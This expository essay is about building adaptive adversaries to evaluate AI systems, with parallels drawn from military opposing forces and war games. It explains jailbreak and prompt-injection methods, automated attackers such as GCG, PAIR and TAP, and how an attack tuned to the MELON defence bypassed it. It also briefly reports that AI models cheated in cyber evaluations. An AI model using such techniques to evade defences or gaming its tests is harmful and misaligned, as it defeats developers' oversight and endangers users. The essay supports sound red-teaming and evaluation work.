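# Adaptive Opposing Forces for AI Evaluation

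## Scripted tests and opponents that adapt

In military training, an opposing force is a standing unit whose job is to play the enemy and try to win. An adaptive opposing force for AI evaluation does the same job against an AI system. It consists of people, programs or both, and changes its attacks according to how the system responds or how its developers have defended it. In most published safety tests of language models, testers instead send the model a list of hostile inputs written beforehand and count how many succeed. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that such tests rest on the assumption that the attacker does not adapt.

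Red teaming is the more familiar term. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines it as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. This term is also military, and American planners used it in the 1960s when they modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed what AI companies and researchers do under that name and found no agreement on its scope, its structure or how to assess it. Some organisations ran a single round of tests and stopped. "Opposing force" is a narrower term because it covers only opponents that persist and try to win.

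### Targets, attacks and success rates

The target is the AI system under test together with its defences, meaning the developer's instructions, any filters on inputs and outputs, and any limits on the tools it can use. Suppose a shop's customer service chatbot has instructions that contain a staff discount code it must never reveal. The model, the instructions and any filter that checks outgoing messages for the code are all part of the target.

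Attacks on such a system can come from its users or from third parties. In a jailbreak, the user seeks forbidden output, as when a customer tries to extract the code from the chatbot. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the system reads. For example, someone might hide a command in a product review. When a customer asks for a summary of the reviews, the chatbot reads the command too and may carry it out. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw that NIST likens to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two attacks by whose intent the attacker works against, the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Not everyone uses the terms this way. NIST calls the third-party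 case "indirect" prompt injection and also counts some attacks by users as prompt injection, while Willison (2024), a software developer, complained of constantly seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

A static test is a set of inputs that testers choose before seeing the target and use unchanged on every target. The result is usually an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that the attacker reached. A judge, which can be a person, a program or a model, decides whether each attack worked.

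A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were allowed. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses ASR@1 and ASR@10 for the share of goals reached within one and ten attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) shows how much the cut-off matters. It used the same three language models as attackers and as targets, in every pairing, over 945 contests of up to fifteen rounds. The attackers succeeded against the three targets in 0%, 0% and 1% of contests in the first round, and in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% over all fifteen rounds. The success rate was still rising when the contests stopped.

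Part of such a rise would occur even if the attacker learned nothing. An attacker with an independent 2% chance of success on each try has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵) of succeeding at least once in fifteen tries. Persistence and adaptation both raise the success rate, so evaluators can't separate their effects using that rate alone.

### From a fixed list to a co-trained attacker

Attackers differ in how much of the target's behaviour can influence their next move. In each example here, the attacker's goal is to get the discount code from the shop's chatbot.

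The simplest attacker is a fixed list of messages, such as a hundred attacks that once worked on other chatbots, which the tester sends one after another. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes such attacks as templates that do not observe the deployed defence. Lists cost little to run, and because every target faces the same inputs, developers can compare one defence with another. However, developers may tune a system to the test, a risk that *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) raises about static benchmarks.

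A scripted sequence takes several steps but does not react to the target's replies. The toy version sends five messages in a set order, beginning with a question about delivery and working up to the code, and it sends all five even if the chatbot gives the code away in its third reply. Feng and colleagues still class this as static because the attacker writes the whole plan before the conversation begins. In their notation, a static attacker draws every message at once from a distribution π(· | q) that depends only on the goal q. It cannot adjust when a message fails or stop once it has succeeded, and the extra messages may push the target back toward refusing.

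A generic optimiser attaches a string of characters to the request, alters the string, and keeps the alterations that make a compliant reply more likely. The best-known example, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), runs 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce a suffix of twenty tokens (word-pieces). The search responds to the target because it is guided by scores, but Nasr and colleagues do not count it as adaptive, since it follows the same procedure against every defence. If the shop installs a filter that rejects gibberish, for example, the optimiser will go on producing gibberish.

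The next kind of attacker uses feedback. In the toy example, a language model reads the chatbot's refusal, notices that it mentions staff policy, and writes its next message as if from a new employee. Formally, the message at turn t comes from π(· | q, earlier messages, earlier replies, earlier scores), where the scores are optional. PAIR and TAP are two widely used methods of this kind. In PAIR, a model rewrites its attack after each reply from the target. TAP develops several lines of attack as a tree and prunes the weak branches.

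What a trained attacker learns is stored in its weights. After thousands of practice conversations, the toy attacker opens more often with the kinds of message that have obtained the code before. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022, using reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier as the source of reward. The target stays frozen while the attacker learns. Training to attack seems to matter in itself, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models without safety training did not automatically attack well.

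At the most adaptive level, attacker and target train together. The shop retrains its chatbot every night on the day's attacks, and the next morning the attacker resumes training against the new chatbot. In the version by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a judge gives each reply a score A between 0 and 1 for how far it serves the attack goal. The attacker earns A, plus credit for well-formed attacks, and the target earns 1 − A. Each is frozen while the other learns. With these rewards alone, the target could score perfectly by refusing everything, so it also trains on harmless requests, where it is rewarded for being helpful. Other researchers have used one model in both roles, or two models with a different learning rule. The attacker's repertoire can still narrow when both sides train. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updates to the target delayed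 this narrowing but did not prevent it.

### Three kinds of adaptation

These steps involve three abilities, and an attacker can have one without the others, so the steps don't form a single scale of adaptiveness. For example, SEMA, a forerunner of the system by Feng and colleagues, learned a great deal in training from the results of its attacks. But it can't adapt within a conversation, because it writes every turn in advance and receives no replies. Engineers call this working in an open loop, whereas a closed-loop attacker bases each message on the previous reply.

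Unlike a scripted sequence, an attacker that uses feedback adapts within an attempt. Adapting across attempts requires memory, either a record of earlier attempts or weights changed by training. Jain and colleagues isolated the effect of such a record. Their attacker opens a fresh session for every attempt, so the target has no record of earlier ones, but the attacker keeps its past inputs, the replies and the scorer's verdicts. Across three scenarios, the attacker won 13 of 36 contests with this history and none of 36 without it, under the same cap of fifteen attempts. Extra attempts therefore cannot explain the difference, and chance is very unlikely to (p ≈ 0.00007), but three scenarios are too few to show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

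The third kind is adaptation to the known design of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an adversary who exploits knowledge of that defence. Nasr and colleagues give an example involving MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model makes any of the same tool calls in both runs. A search attack given no information about this mechanism succeeded 76% of the time, because some of its inputs happened to work only in the first run. When the search was given a full description of MELON, it quickly found inputs designed to work only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

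Even a little knowledge of the target model can help an attacker. In *False Floors* (2026), an attacker that used one fixed template succeeded 70.3% of the time, while an attacker that knew which model it faced and chose a template to suit it succeeded 80.6% of the time. Three of the six templates were unavailable for at least one model, so part of the gain could come from having more templates to choose from.

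| Attacker | Adapts to replies within an attempt | Adapts across attempts | Adapts to the defence's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | No | No | No |
| Scripted sequence | No | No | Only if its author planned for the defence |
| Generic optimiser | No | Yes, through scores | No |
| Attacker that uses feedback | Yes | If it keeps a record | If it has a description of the defence |
| Trained attacker | If it works in a closed loop | Yes, through its weights | Indirectly, if it trained against the defended target |
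| Co-trained attacker | If it works in a closed loop | Yes, through its weights | Indirectly, as the target changes |

The word "adaptive" in a paper's title may refer to any of these columns. Athalye and colleagues used it for the last one. In much recent work on language models, it refers to the first or second, so two papers that report an "adaptive" success rate can have measured quite different things.

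### What happened with image classifiers

The insistence on knowing the defence comes from an earlier field. Neural networks that label images are open to adversarial examples, pictures with changes too small for a person to notice that make the network give the wrong label. Finding one takes little ingenuity. The attacker computes how the network's error L would change with each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases L, pulls the picture back within a permitted distance of the original, and repeats:

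xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · normalize(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

Here y is the correct label, α is the step size, and Proj is the operation that pulls the result back. Researchers proposed many defences against this procedure, but stronger attacks soon defeated most of them.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose inventors claimed that they held against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven owed their apparent strength to what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that they spoiled the loss gradient the attack follows but left the underlying weakness in place. One of the seven resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its inventors attacked it using a small set of fixed random patterns, reported 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over the wider range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient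 over random draws of the resizing and padding, and accuracy fell to zero. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

The two defences whose claims survived both used adversarial training, which puts attacks into the training data. The stronger one chose the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where δ is the worst permitted change to the picture x. It still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack. With an optimising attacker inside the training loop, it is a clear ancestor of co-training.

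Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still got past all thirteen of the newer defences they attacked. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence without considering what the new defence required.

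One of the thirteen blended each picture with others before classifying it. Its inventors reported 63.4% accuracy against an attack that ignored the blending and roughly 57% against one they called adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending step in their attack and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the same adversarially trained network scored without blending. They regard a small gap between the results of attacks that ignore a defence and those of adaptive attacks as a warning sign that the adaptive attack is weak. Not every defence failed this completely (one fell from 55% to 37%), and they did not claim that the underlying techniques were worthless.

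Research on language models then largely returned to fixed lists. Nasr and colleagues blame the lack of a reliable attack that needs little compute. Against image classifiers, a simple program did better than any human. Attacks on language models were harder to automate because text comes in discrete units, and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Automated attacks were therefore slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune, and expert humans routinely beat them. Researchers who proposed a defence mostly tested it with old attack prompts or a generic optimiser given little compute. Nasr and colleagues judged this worse than the practice in image research ten years before, and supported that judgement by fully or substantially defeating twelve published defences.

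Trained attackers have become more common since then, but cost still limits testing. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* used 420 cases for static attacks but only 40 for adaptive ones, because running every adaptive attack on every case was too expensive. Against defences where static attacks had low success rates, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. However, the 40 cases came from a subset selected as vulnerable, so the static and adaptive rates are not directly comparable.

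Anyone testing an AI system has to work out how to build an opponent that adapts and how much fixed tests miss. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need tuning by hand for each defence, which would limit the role of a standing force of programs. An adaptive attacker usually makes far more attempts than a fixed test contains, so its higher success rate does not by itself show that adapting helped. A fair comparison uses the same target, goals and number of attempts for fixed and adaptive tests, as Jain and colleagues did on a small scale.

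## How military opposing forces work and what their record shows

Militaries have kept permanent opposing forces for more than fifty years, long enough to learn what makes them useful and how their sponsors can undermine them. The best known is based at the National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert, which the US Army created in 1981 to prepare its brigades for the first battle of a war. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment has filled this role since 1994, playing the soldiers of several fictional countries.

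In a training circular, the U.S. Army (2011) describes an opposing force as one that "exists for the purpose of training U.S. forces for potential combat operations". It combines features of many real armies and irregular groups. Trainers copy a single country only when a unit is preparing for a known enemy. The U.S. Army's *Combat Training Center Program* (2018), the regulation for the training centres, requires the opponent to be freethinking and to have "an equal chance to win", but it also lets trainers adjust the opponent's capabilities to suit what the visiting unit needs to practise.

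A visiting brigade first assembles its troops and vehicles as it would on arriving in a war zone. It then fights the regiment across the desert, using laser equipment that simulates hits, while a separate operations group controls the scenario. The controllers must let the consequences of each decision develop fully so that commanders can see cause and effect. The soldiers and their leaders then hold an after-action review to work out for themselves what happened, why, and how to do better. The U.S. Army keeps similar professional opponents in Louisiana, Germany and Kansas.

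How freely opposing-force soldiers may improvise depends on their rank. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a Pentagon briefing transcript, Major General Dean Cash drew on his time commanding the center to explain that a young soldier in the regiment acts freely, but its commander is "a condition set". The commander can think as he likes, but he has to present the visitors with the situation they came to practise.

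The regiment also has to keep up with real enemies. Writing for the Modern War Institute, its commander and four other officers describe how they drew on the war in Ukraine to reorganise it after six months of debate in 2024 and 2025. Their budget was largely fixed, so they combined their existing scouts, anti-tank platoons and drones into one new squadron. Crewed vehicles hold a zone three to five kilometres deep in front of the main force, and drones and jamming teams cover another five to ten kilometres beyond it, so a brigade comes under observation and attack long before it reaches the main defence.

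### Why the regiment usually wins

Visiting brigades seldom beat the regiment that serves as the National Training Center's opposing force. Rosenberger, who commanded the regiment in the late 1990s, set out at the time to explain why in *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 1*. The regiment then had the oldest fighting equipment in the active Army, and the brigades it beat had the newest. Its current officers still consider it the weaker force, estimating its combat power at 40% of an armoured brigade's.

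Rosenberger's answer was organisation and training. The regiment's tanks, infantry, engineers and other arms lived and trained together permanently, whereas a visiting brigade was a temporary collection of units that had rarely trained as one. The regiment's soldiers learned to fight from just three manuals, one of them on the opposing force's own doctrine, and they constantly practised a few drills. After each exercise they held a review, and anyone who fell short repeated the task until they met the standard. The constant drilling also maintained skills in a unit that lost about 40% of its people every year and had to train some 1,000 newcomers.

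He thought certification might be the most important difference. Before fighting with the regiment, every soldier and leader had to pass written and oral exams, serve an apprenticeship and show they could do the job in the field. A company commander, for example, had to prove that he could run the company's march formations and battle drills and direct its supporting fire. The rest of the Army had no such requirement, even for officers about to command a brigade.

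Rosenberger denied that the regiment won simply because it fought more often and knew the ground. That is hard to accept in full, because he wrote in his own essay that walks over the terrain were the most influential tool in the training programme and that nothing mattered more than practising often enough. Readers who commented on a later reprint raised similar doubts. One noted that the Army had since reorganised its brigades much as Rosenberger wanted, and that the regiment still regularly beat them. This reader added that the regiment usually defends and knows what the visitors are trying to achieve. Another remarked that its soldiers go home to shower and sleep, and suggested sending the regiment to the Louisiana centre to see how it did there.

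Testing the opposing force on unfamiliar ground would be a good experiment, because its organisation and training would stay the same. Without that test, the evidence consists of a commander's account of his own unit and the remarks of a few readers. Familiar ground probably explains part of the unit's success, and organisation and training another part. The dispute matters to anyone building an AI attacker, because one with a high success rate may only have learned a single target or test environment very well, and may do much worse against the next.

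### Missile tests and Top Gun

The air war over Vietnam offers better evidence on what a realistic opponent achieves, and it also shows how badly a fixed test can mislead. In the early 1960s, American planners expected fighters to destroy their enemies with long-range missiles. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) compares test predictions with combat results. Operational tests suggested that the radar-guided AIM-7 Sparrow would hit 71% of the time and the heat-seeking AIM-9 Sidewinder 65%. From 1965 to 1968, crews fired about 330 AIM-7s for about 27 kills, a success rate below 9%. The AIM-9B, the Sidewinder version then in use, brought down an aircraft in about 15% of shots.

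Nearly all the tests used drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre, and testers artificially strengthened the radar returns of many of them. The missiles were also stored and handled more carefully than they would be in a war. When one failed, testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test rather than the design. That habit would have inflated the results whatever the target did, so an evasive enemy cannot account for the whole gap. Poor training also contributed, according to a 1968 Navy investigation led by Captain Frank Ault.

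The enemy also adapted. In 1967 North Vietnamese MiG-21 pilots, guided by ground controllers, began to approach American formations at low altitude, climb behind them and make a single fast pass, often before the Americans saw them. Between July 1967 and March 1968 the United States lost 26 aircraft in air combat and shot down only 24.

When the bombing stopped in 1968, the Air Force and the Navy responded differently. The Air Force looked mainly for technical remedies, such as a gun for its F-4 fighters and better warning of approaching MiGs. Its pilots kept training against aircraft like their own, and commanders strictly limited manoeuvring for safety. On Ault's recommendation, the Navy opened a fighter weapons school, better known as Top Gun, where crews practised against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance. The air war resumed in 1972, and by the middle of that year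 more than 200 naval aviators had trained at the school.

| January 1972 to January 1973 | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| MiGs shot down | 24 | 48 |
| Aircraft lost to MiGs | 2 | 24 |
| Practice against MiG-like aircraft | From 1969 | First squadron formed October 1972 |
| Newest heat-seeking missile | AIM-9G: 23 kills from 50 shots | AIM-9J: 4 kills from 31 attempted launches |
| Warning of MiGs | Radar ships, with controllers trained to direct air combat | A new intelligence centre from late July 1972, often out of contact |
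| Combat experience | Crews returned for several cruises | Most crews left after a year or 100 missions |

The Navy's ratio of kills to losses was 12 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for the Air Force. In the last thirteen months before the pause, Navy pilots shot down nine MiGs for six losses. Angevine concludes that training appears to have been the key difference, but the lower rows of the table contain several other possible explanations.

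The Navy used a better missile, partly because Top Gun instructors told crews to avoid the unreliable AIM-7. The Navy scored 23 of its 24 kills with the AIM-9, while the Air Force kept relying on the AIM-7 and scored 30 of its 48 kills with it.

Better warning is harder to rule out as an explanation. The Air Force's kill ratio rose to almost 4 to 1 after it opened its intelligence centre, Teaball, and the year's totals imply a ratio of roughly 1.4 to 1 before that. The Air Force had made no comparable change to its training by then, so better information alone may have raised the ratio a great deal. The Navy had already had such information for years, but its controllers had also worked closely with Top Gun graduates, so the effects of warning and training are difficult to separate.

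Pilot rotation supports the same conclusion. The Air Force would not send anyone on a second tour until every pilot had served one. Its fighter pilots' average flying time in their type of aircraft fell from over 500 hours in 1965 to 240 by June 1968. Navy crews returned for repeated tours, so a small group with long experience did most of the fighting.

Chance is a weaker explanation, because a gap this wide would appear about one time in a hundred if every kill or loss were an independent event with the same odds in both services. The Navy's exact ratio is still sensitive to small changes, since two more losses would have cut it to 6 to 1.

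In interviews after the war, Air Force crews named training as the first reason for the Navy's success. Navy pilots said that meeting real MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". Practice against a realistic opponent probably helped, but the evidence cannot show how much. Top Gun also taught crews how to use their missiles, so even a clean comparison would have measured the effect of the whole course, not just the practice opponent.

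The Air Force was convinced enough to copy the idea, and in October 1972 it formed its first aggressor squadron, a unit that flies as the enemy. A few years later it added Red Flag, a series of large exercises against such squadrons. Research had indicated that most combat losses occurred in a pilot's first ten missions, and Red Flag was meant to let pilots fly those ten missions in training.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

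Thirty years later, in Millennium Challenge 2002, the opposing force won too early and the exercise's sponsors set its victory aside. U.S. Joint Forces Command described the exercise as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. It cost $250 million, involved 13,500 people and combined computer simulation with live troops at nine sites. The command wanted to assess several new ideas about warfare, chiefly "rapid decisive operations", which relied on superior information to win quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led a Red team of 90 people playing a hostile power in the Gulf, against 350 on the American side, Blue. A control cell ran the exercise. Before it began, General Buck Kernan, the command's head, promised free play and said that Red could win.

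Two detailed accounts describe the Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise. For *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) interviewed most of the senior officers involved. Van Riper (2002) wrote *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a secret report, three days before the exercise ended. The Pentagon released part of the report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive requested it (National Security Archive, 2024).

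Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and decided to strike first. He knew Blue could intercept electronic messages, so couriers carried his most sensitive orders and control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. When the American fleet came within range, Red fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats loaded with explosives rushed the warships. By Zenko's account, 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank in five or ten minutes.

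The control cell then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper reports that the controllers worked backwards from the minimum fleet Blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience had assessed the damage for the exercise and reached a far higher figure. A fault in the simulation, discovered later, had prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. When the officer removed every hit by those missiles, his count fell by one ship.

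Night operations also caused trouble. The control cell lacked the staff to work around the clock, so it had declared the hours from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. "non-experimental" and told Red not to begin any major attack during them. The controllers revised these rules on 28 July and again early on 29 July. Under the last version for land forces, Red could not initiate combat "but Blue may". Van Riper objected strongly to losing half of every day but judged that the rule changes did little harm to the assessment.

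A far more serious intervention came later on 29 July, when the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, on the grounds that Blue had not yet created the conditions for its landing. Controllers told Red's air defences to switch on their radars and absorb the expected strikes. If the strikes failed, the controllers would turn off the surviving launchers. They also forbade Red to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

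Controllers scripted much more than the landing. On 5 August Blue found that it could not assemble enough strength to take four disputed islands, so the control cell had Red's forces on two of them surrender. Blue's surveillance also failed to find the Red commander in the simulation, so controllers supplied his location every day until 9 August, when a Blue raid killed him as scheduled. Van Riper called the result "preordained". In its final report, which Zenko quotes, the command conceded that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

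Kernan defended the exercise at the Pentagon briefing in September, arguing that Van Riper had treated an experiment as a contest. The transport aircraft for the live landing were available for only 36 hours because the services needed them for real operations. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemical weapons, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere. The commander in the exercise could do neither, so the organisers ruled the weapons out. Van Riper recorded at the time that the director gave him different reasons, first that using chemical weapons did not fit the character he was playing, and later that the exercise's level of secrecy did not allow for Blue's response.

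Kernan also disputed what the sunk fleet showed. Live ships had to keep to training lanes close to shore, and the simulation had moved the virtual fleet to match them. The Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. Controllers had also switched off the ships' self-defence systems in the model because the simulated weapons kept firing at civilian traffic. These are good reasons not to treat the loss of 19 ships as a forecast, and the recount of air-launched missiles does not address the fleet's position. The surprise is harder to dismiss, because Cash admitted at the same briefing that the intelligence method under test had failed to warn Blue's staff of the strike. He and others who could see both sides knew it was coming.

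### When a constraint decides the result

Every exercise with live troops needs constraints. In an interview for Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Zenko pointed out that a fifth of the forces were training live, and that their part made no sense without a fleet. The 36-hour window was a similar constraint, since it was in place before the first shot and would have been the same whichever side was ahead. The controllers, by contrast, ordered the surrender of the two islands to prevent a result they did not want.

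The refloating falls between these cases. The controllers had a sound reason to bring the ships back, but they did not have to cancel the defeat to do so. They could have recorded a Red victory, noted the doubts about the model and begun a second battle with a new fleet. They could also have let the live landing go ahead and counted how many aircraft Red would have shot down. A constraint makes an exercise possible when its purpose does not depend on who is winning and controllers record what the opponent would otherwise have achieved. If they instead choose it for the outcome it produces and then treat that outcome as evidence, the constraint decides the result.

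By this standard, much depends on who keeps the record. In War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Gary Anderson, who served on the Red side, and Dave Dilegge write that the control cell promised to include the earlier defeats in the analysis but did not. They say controllers restored Blue's forces several times, removing some of Red's capabilities each time, until Blue could hold its own. Van Riper describes only one refloating of Blue's ships, but adds that controllers kept overriding the simulation's results for air and land forces.

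Anderson and Dilegge trace the problem to the staff who had developed the new concepts, who also supervised Blue, Red and the control cell and analysed the results. Kernan's deputy afterwards declared the concepts validated, but in September Kernan put forward only two of the four main ones and said the others needed more work. Even so, an exercise gives very little evidence that a defence works if the defender's sponsor can overrule the attacker.

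### What carries over to AI testing

Several military practices have a direct equivalent in AI evaluation:

- A permanent opponent keeps its skill between tests. The regiment preserves it through manuals and constant practice, despite heavy turnover. In an AI opposing force, stored records and weights can do the same job.
- The opponent proves its competence before its results count. If an attacker has never broken a target known to be weak, its failure against a new one says little about the new one's strength.
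- It differs from the side it tests. Air Force pilots who trained only against their own type of aircraft were poorly prepared for MiGs, and an attacker built from the same model as its target may share that model's blind spots.
- Its victories stay on the record, even when testers have to reset the target in order to continue.
- The control cell does not answer to the developers of the system under test.
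- A review follows each contest, and it establishes why an attack worked as well as whether it did.

The evidence for these practices is uneven. Only training against a dissimilar opponent is supported by combat results, and those are confounded. The case for certification rests on Rosenberger's judgement. Millennium Challenge is a single exercise, but its record shows in unusual detail what happens without an independent control cell.

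Other features do not transfer, mainly because the regiment exists to train the brigades it fights, while an evaluation exists to measure its target. A trainer can adjust the enemy's strength to suit the lesson, but an evaluator who did that for each target could no longer compare the targets' scores. Losing to the regiment is also a poor measure of a brigade, since nearly every brigade loses. The Army does use the training centres partly for assessment, since commanders consider the feedback when they judge whether a unit is ready to deploy. AI developers also want both lessons and scores, but once they have retrained a system on old attacks, they need new ones to score it.

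The requirement of an equal chance to win has no clear meaning for most AI systems either. Someone trying to extract a secret from a chatbot may need to succeed only once in a thousand attempts, and the developer needs to know how likely that is even if the two sides are unevenly matched.

Testing software also avoids most of the practical problems offered as excuses for Millennium Challenge. Testers can return a chatbot to its starting state and run the same contest again, with no aircraft or troops waiting. Kernan said he would have preferred to test many of his concepts in simulation for this reason. But easy repetition also lets a program keep attacking until something works, which the regiment cannot do during a brigade's visit, so evaluators have to cap the number of attempts beforehand.

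## Deciding whom the adversary represents and what it may do

Before an opposing force starts work, testers should write a brief that states whom the adversary represents, what it wants, what access it has, what it knows about the defences, how many attempts it may make, what counts as success, what it must not do and when the test stops. Without this brief, nobody can interpret the adversary's success rate, because a system may resist some opponents much better than others.

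Cyber red teams, which companies hire to break into their networks, settle most of these points with the client beforehand in written rules of engagement. AI testers seldom report doing so. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming, none of which described this step. Some testers may have agreed on rules without reporting them, but readers then have to guess who the attacker was meant to be.

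### Identity and goal

An assistant that reads its user's email and manages a calendar could be attacked by a stranger who emails the user, a colleague who shares the calendar, or the user. Each reaches the assistant differently, so a test against strangers doesn't show how it handles colleagues. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) suggests further questions, including what motivates the attackers, how many there are, and whether they can find out which model they face. The number of attackers matters because banning an account stops a lone attacker but does little against a thousand who share what they learn.

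The adversary's goal can be narrow, such as obtaining the location of one private meeting, or as broad as "make the assistant do harm". Success rates for broad goals are hard to interpret because testers tend to pursue whatever is easiest. In exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some evaluators with little time kept probing the same area because harmful outputs were easy to obtain there. A high success rate in such a test shows that the easiest area is weak, but harder areas may not have been tested.

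### Three levels of access

Access determines how much the adversary can learn from each attempt. An adversary with full internals, often called white-box access, has the model's weights, so it can calculate which changes to an input would make the reply it wants more likely, and it can retrain the model. An adversary with outputs and scores sees each reply and the probabilities behind it. With outputs only, it sees what an ordinary user sees. The usual term for these last two levels, "black-box", does not distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues, for example, apply it both to attackers who can read an image classifier's scores and to members of the public.

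Scores are valuable because they reveal progress. Suppose the email assistant refuses two requests, and the probability of refusal was 99.9% for one and 80% for the other. An adversary that sees the scores will build on the request that came closer, while one that sees only outputs has two identical refusals. With enough queries, scores can even substitute for internals. An attacker who holds the weights of an image classifier can compute the slope of its error L in a single pass. An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the slope by nudging each number in the picture in turn:

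∂L/∂xⱼ ≈ [L(x + h·eⱼ) − L(x)] / h

Here h is a small change and eⱼ picks out the j-th number. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains about 150,000 numbers, so this method needs about 150,000 queries for each step of the attack, though some other methods need fewer. Testers therefore have to set the adversary's access and attempt budget together.

An attacker can ignore any access it does not need, so withstanding one with full access to a system's internals should be the strongest result, provided the attacker uses that access well. Automated attacks that use a language model's weights have often done worse than skilled people who see only its replies.

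The level of access should also match how the model reaches its users. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and Wang and colleagues note that a few rounds of retraining generally break its safeguards. A test that provides the weights but forbids retraining therefore omits the easiest attack on such a model. Wang and colleagues still see a use for full access when a developer plans to keep the weights private and wants a higher standard of robustness before release.

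### Knowledge of the defences

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to whole systems, and it underlies Athalye and colleagues' definition of an adaptive attack. Knowing how a system works can help an attacker considerably, as the tests of MELON showed.

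The main argument for the principle is that designs rarely stay secret. Staff leave, suppliers publish documentation, and attackers work out much of the rest by probing. A company can replace a leaked key in minutes but may need months to replace a leaked design. Nobody can predict how long a secret will last, so a good score that depends on one may become invalid without warning. The case for assuming ample computation is similar, because computing gets cheaper and people with few resources can copy an attack once a well-funded group has found it.

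The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because most defences for language models, such as a filter trained to spot hostile emails, have no key separate from their design. The nearest thing to a key might be a random marker that the developer generates for each session to separate instructions from data. Kerckhoffs's principle gives testers a reason to reveal the filter to the adversary but no reason to reveal the marker, so the brief should list what stays secret.

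Wang and colleagues object that an attacker with full access and unlimited queries may be unlike anyone the system will face. Most people cannot see a model's weights, and a developer can patch the model or ban users who send it endless hostile requests. They also note that researchers have tried for more than a decade, without success, to protect image classifiers against small changes to pictures made by attackers with full access. A test that every system fails cannot help a buyer choose between systems, and preparing for it may divert effort from defending against real attacks.

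This objection is much stronger against unlimited attempts than against knowledge of the design. A developer can limit the number of attempts, at least per account, and check that the limit works, but can't be as confident that attackers don't know the design. A sensible default is to describe the defences to the adversary and allow it only as many attempts as the system's monitoring would permit.

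### Attempts, success, limits and stopping

The attempt budget should cover preparation as well as messages to the target, because an adversary that practises on its own copy of the target sends no messages for the developer to count. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* reports that preparation equivalent to only eight hours on one high-end processor improved a hacking agent's results on a set of security puzzles by more than 40% relative to its baseline.

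Some testers choose a budget that makes results comparable, even if it is unrealistic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limits its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens each. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do but allows comparison over time. Such a score can track progress but does not establish an upper bound on risk.

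Testers need to define success before they see any results. For example, they need to decide whether the adversary has won if the email assistant drafts a message containing the secret and then waits for the user's approval. Deciding this afterwards would let them push the score in either direction. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises testers to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation and to score the request separately from the response. The definition should also cover which routes to the goal are legitimate, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even with a clear definition, the judge can make mistakes, so testers also need to check the judge's decisions.

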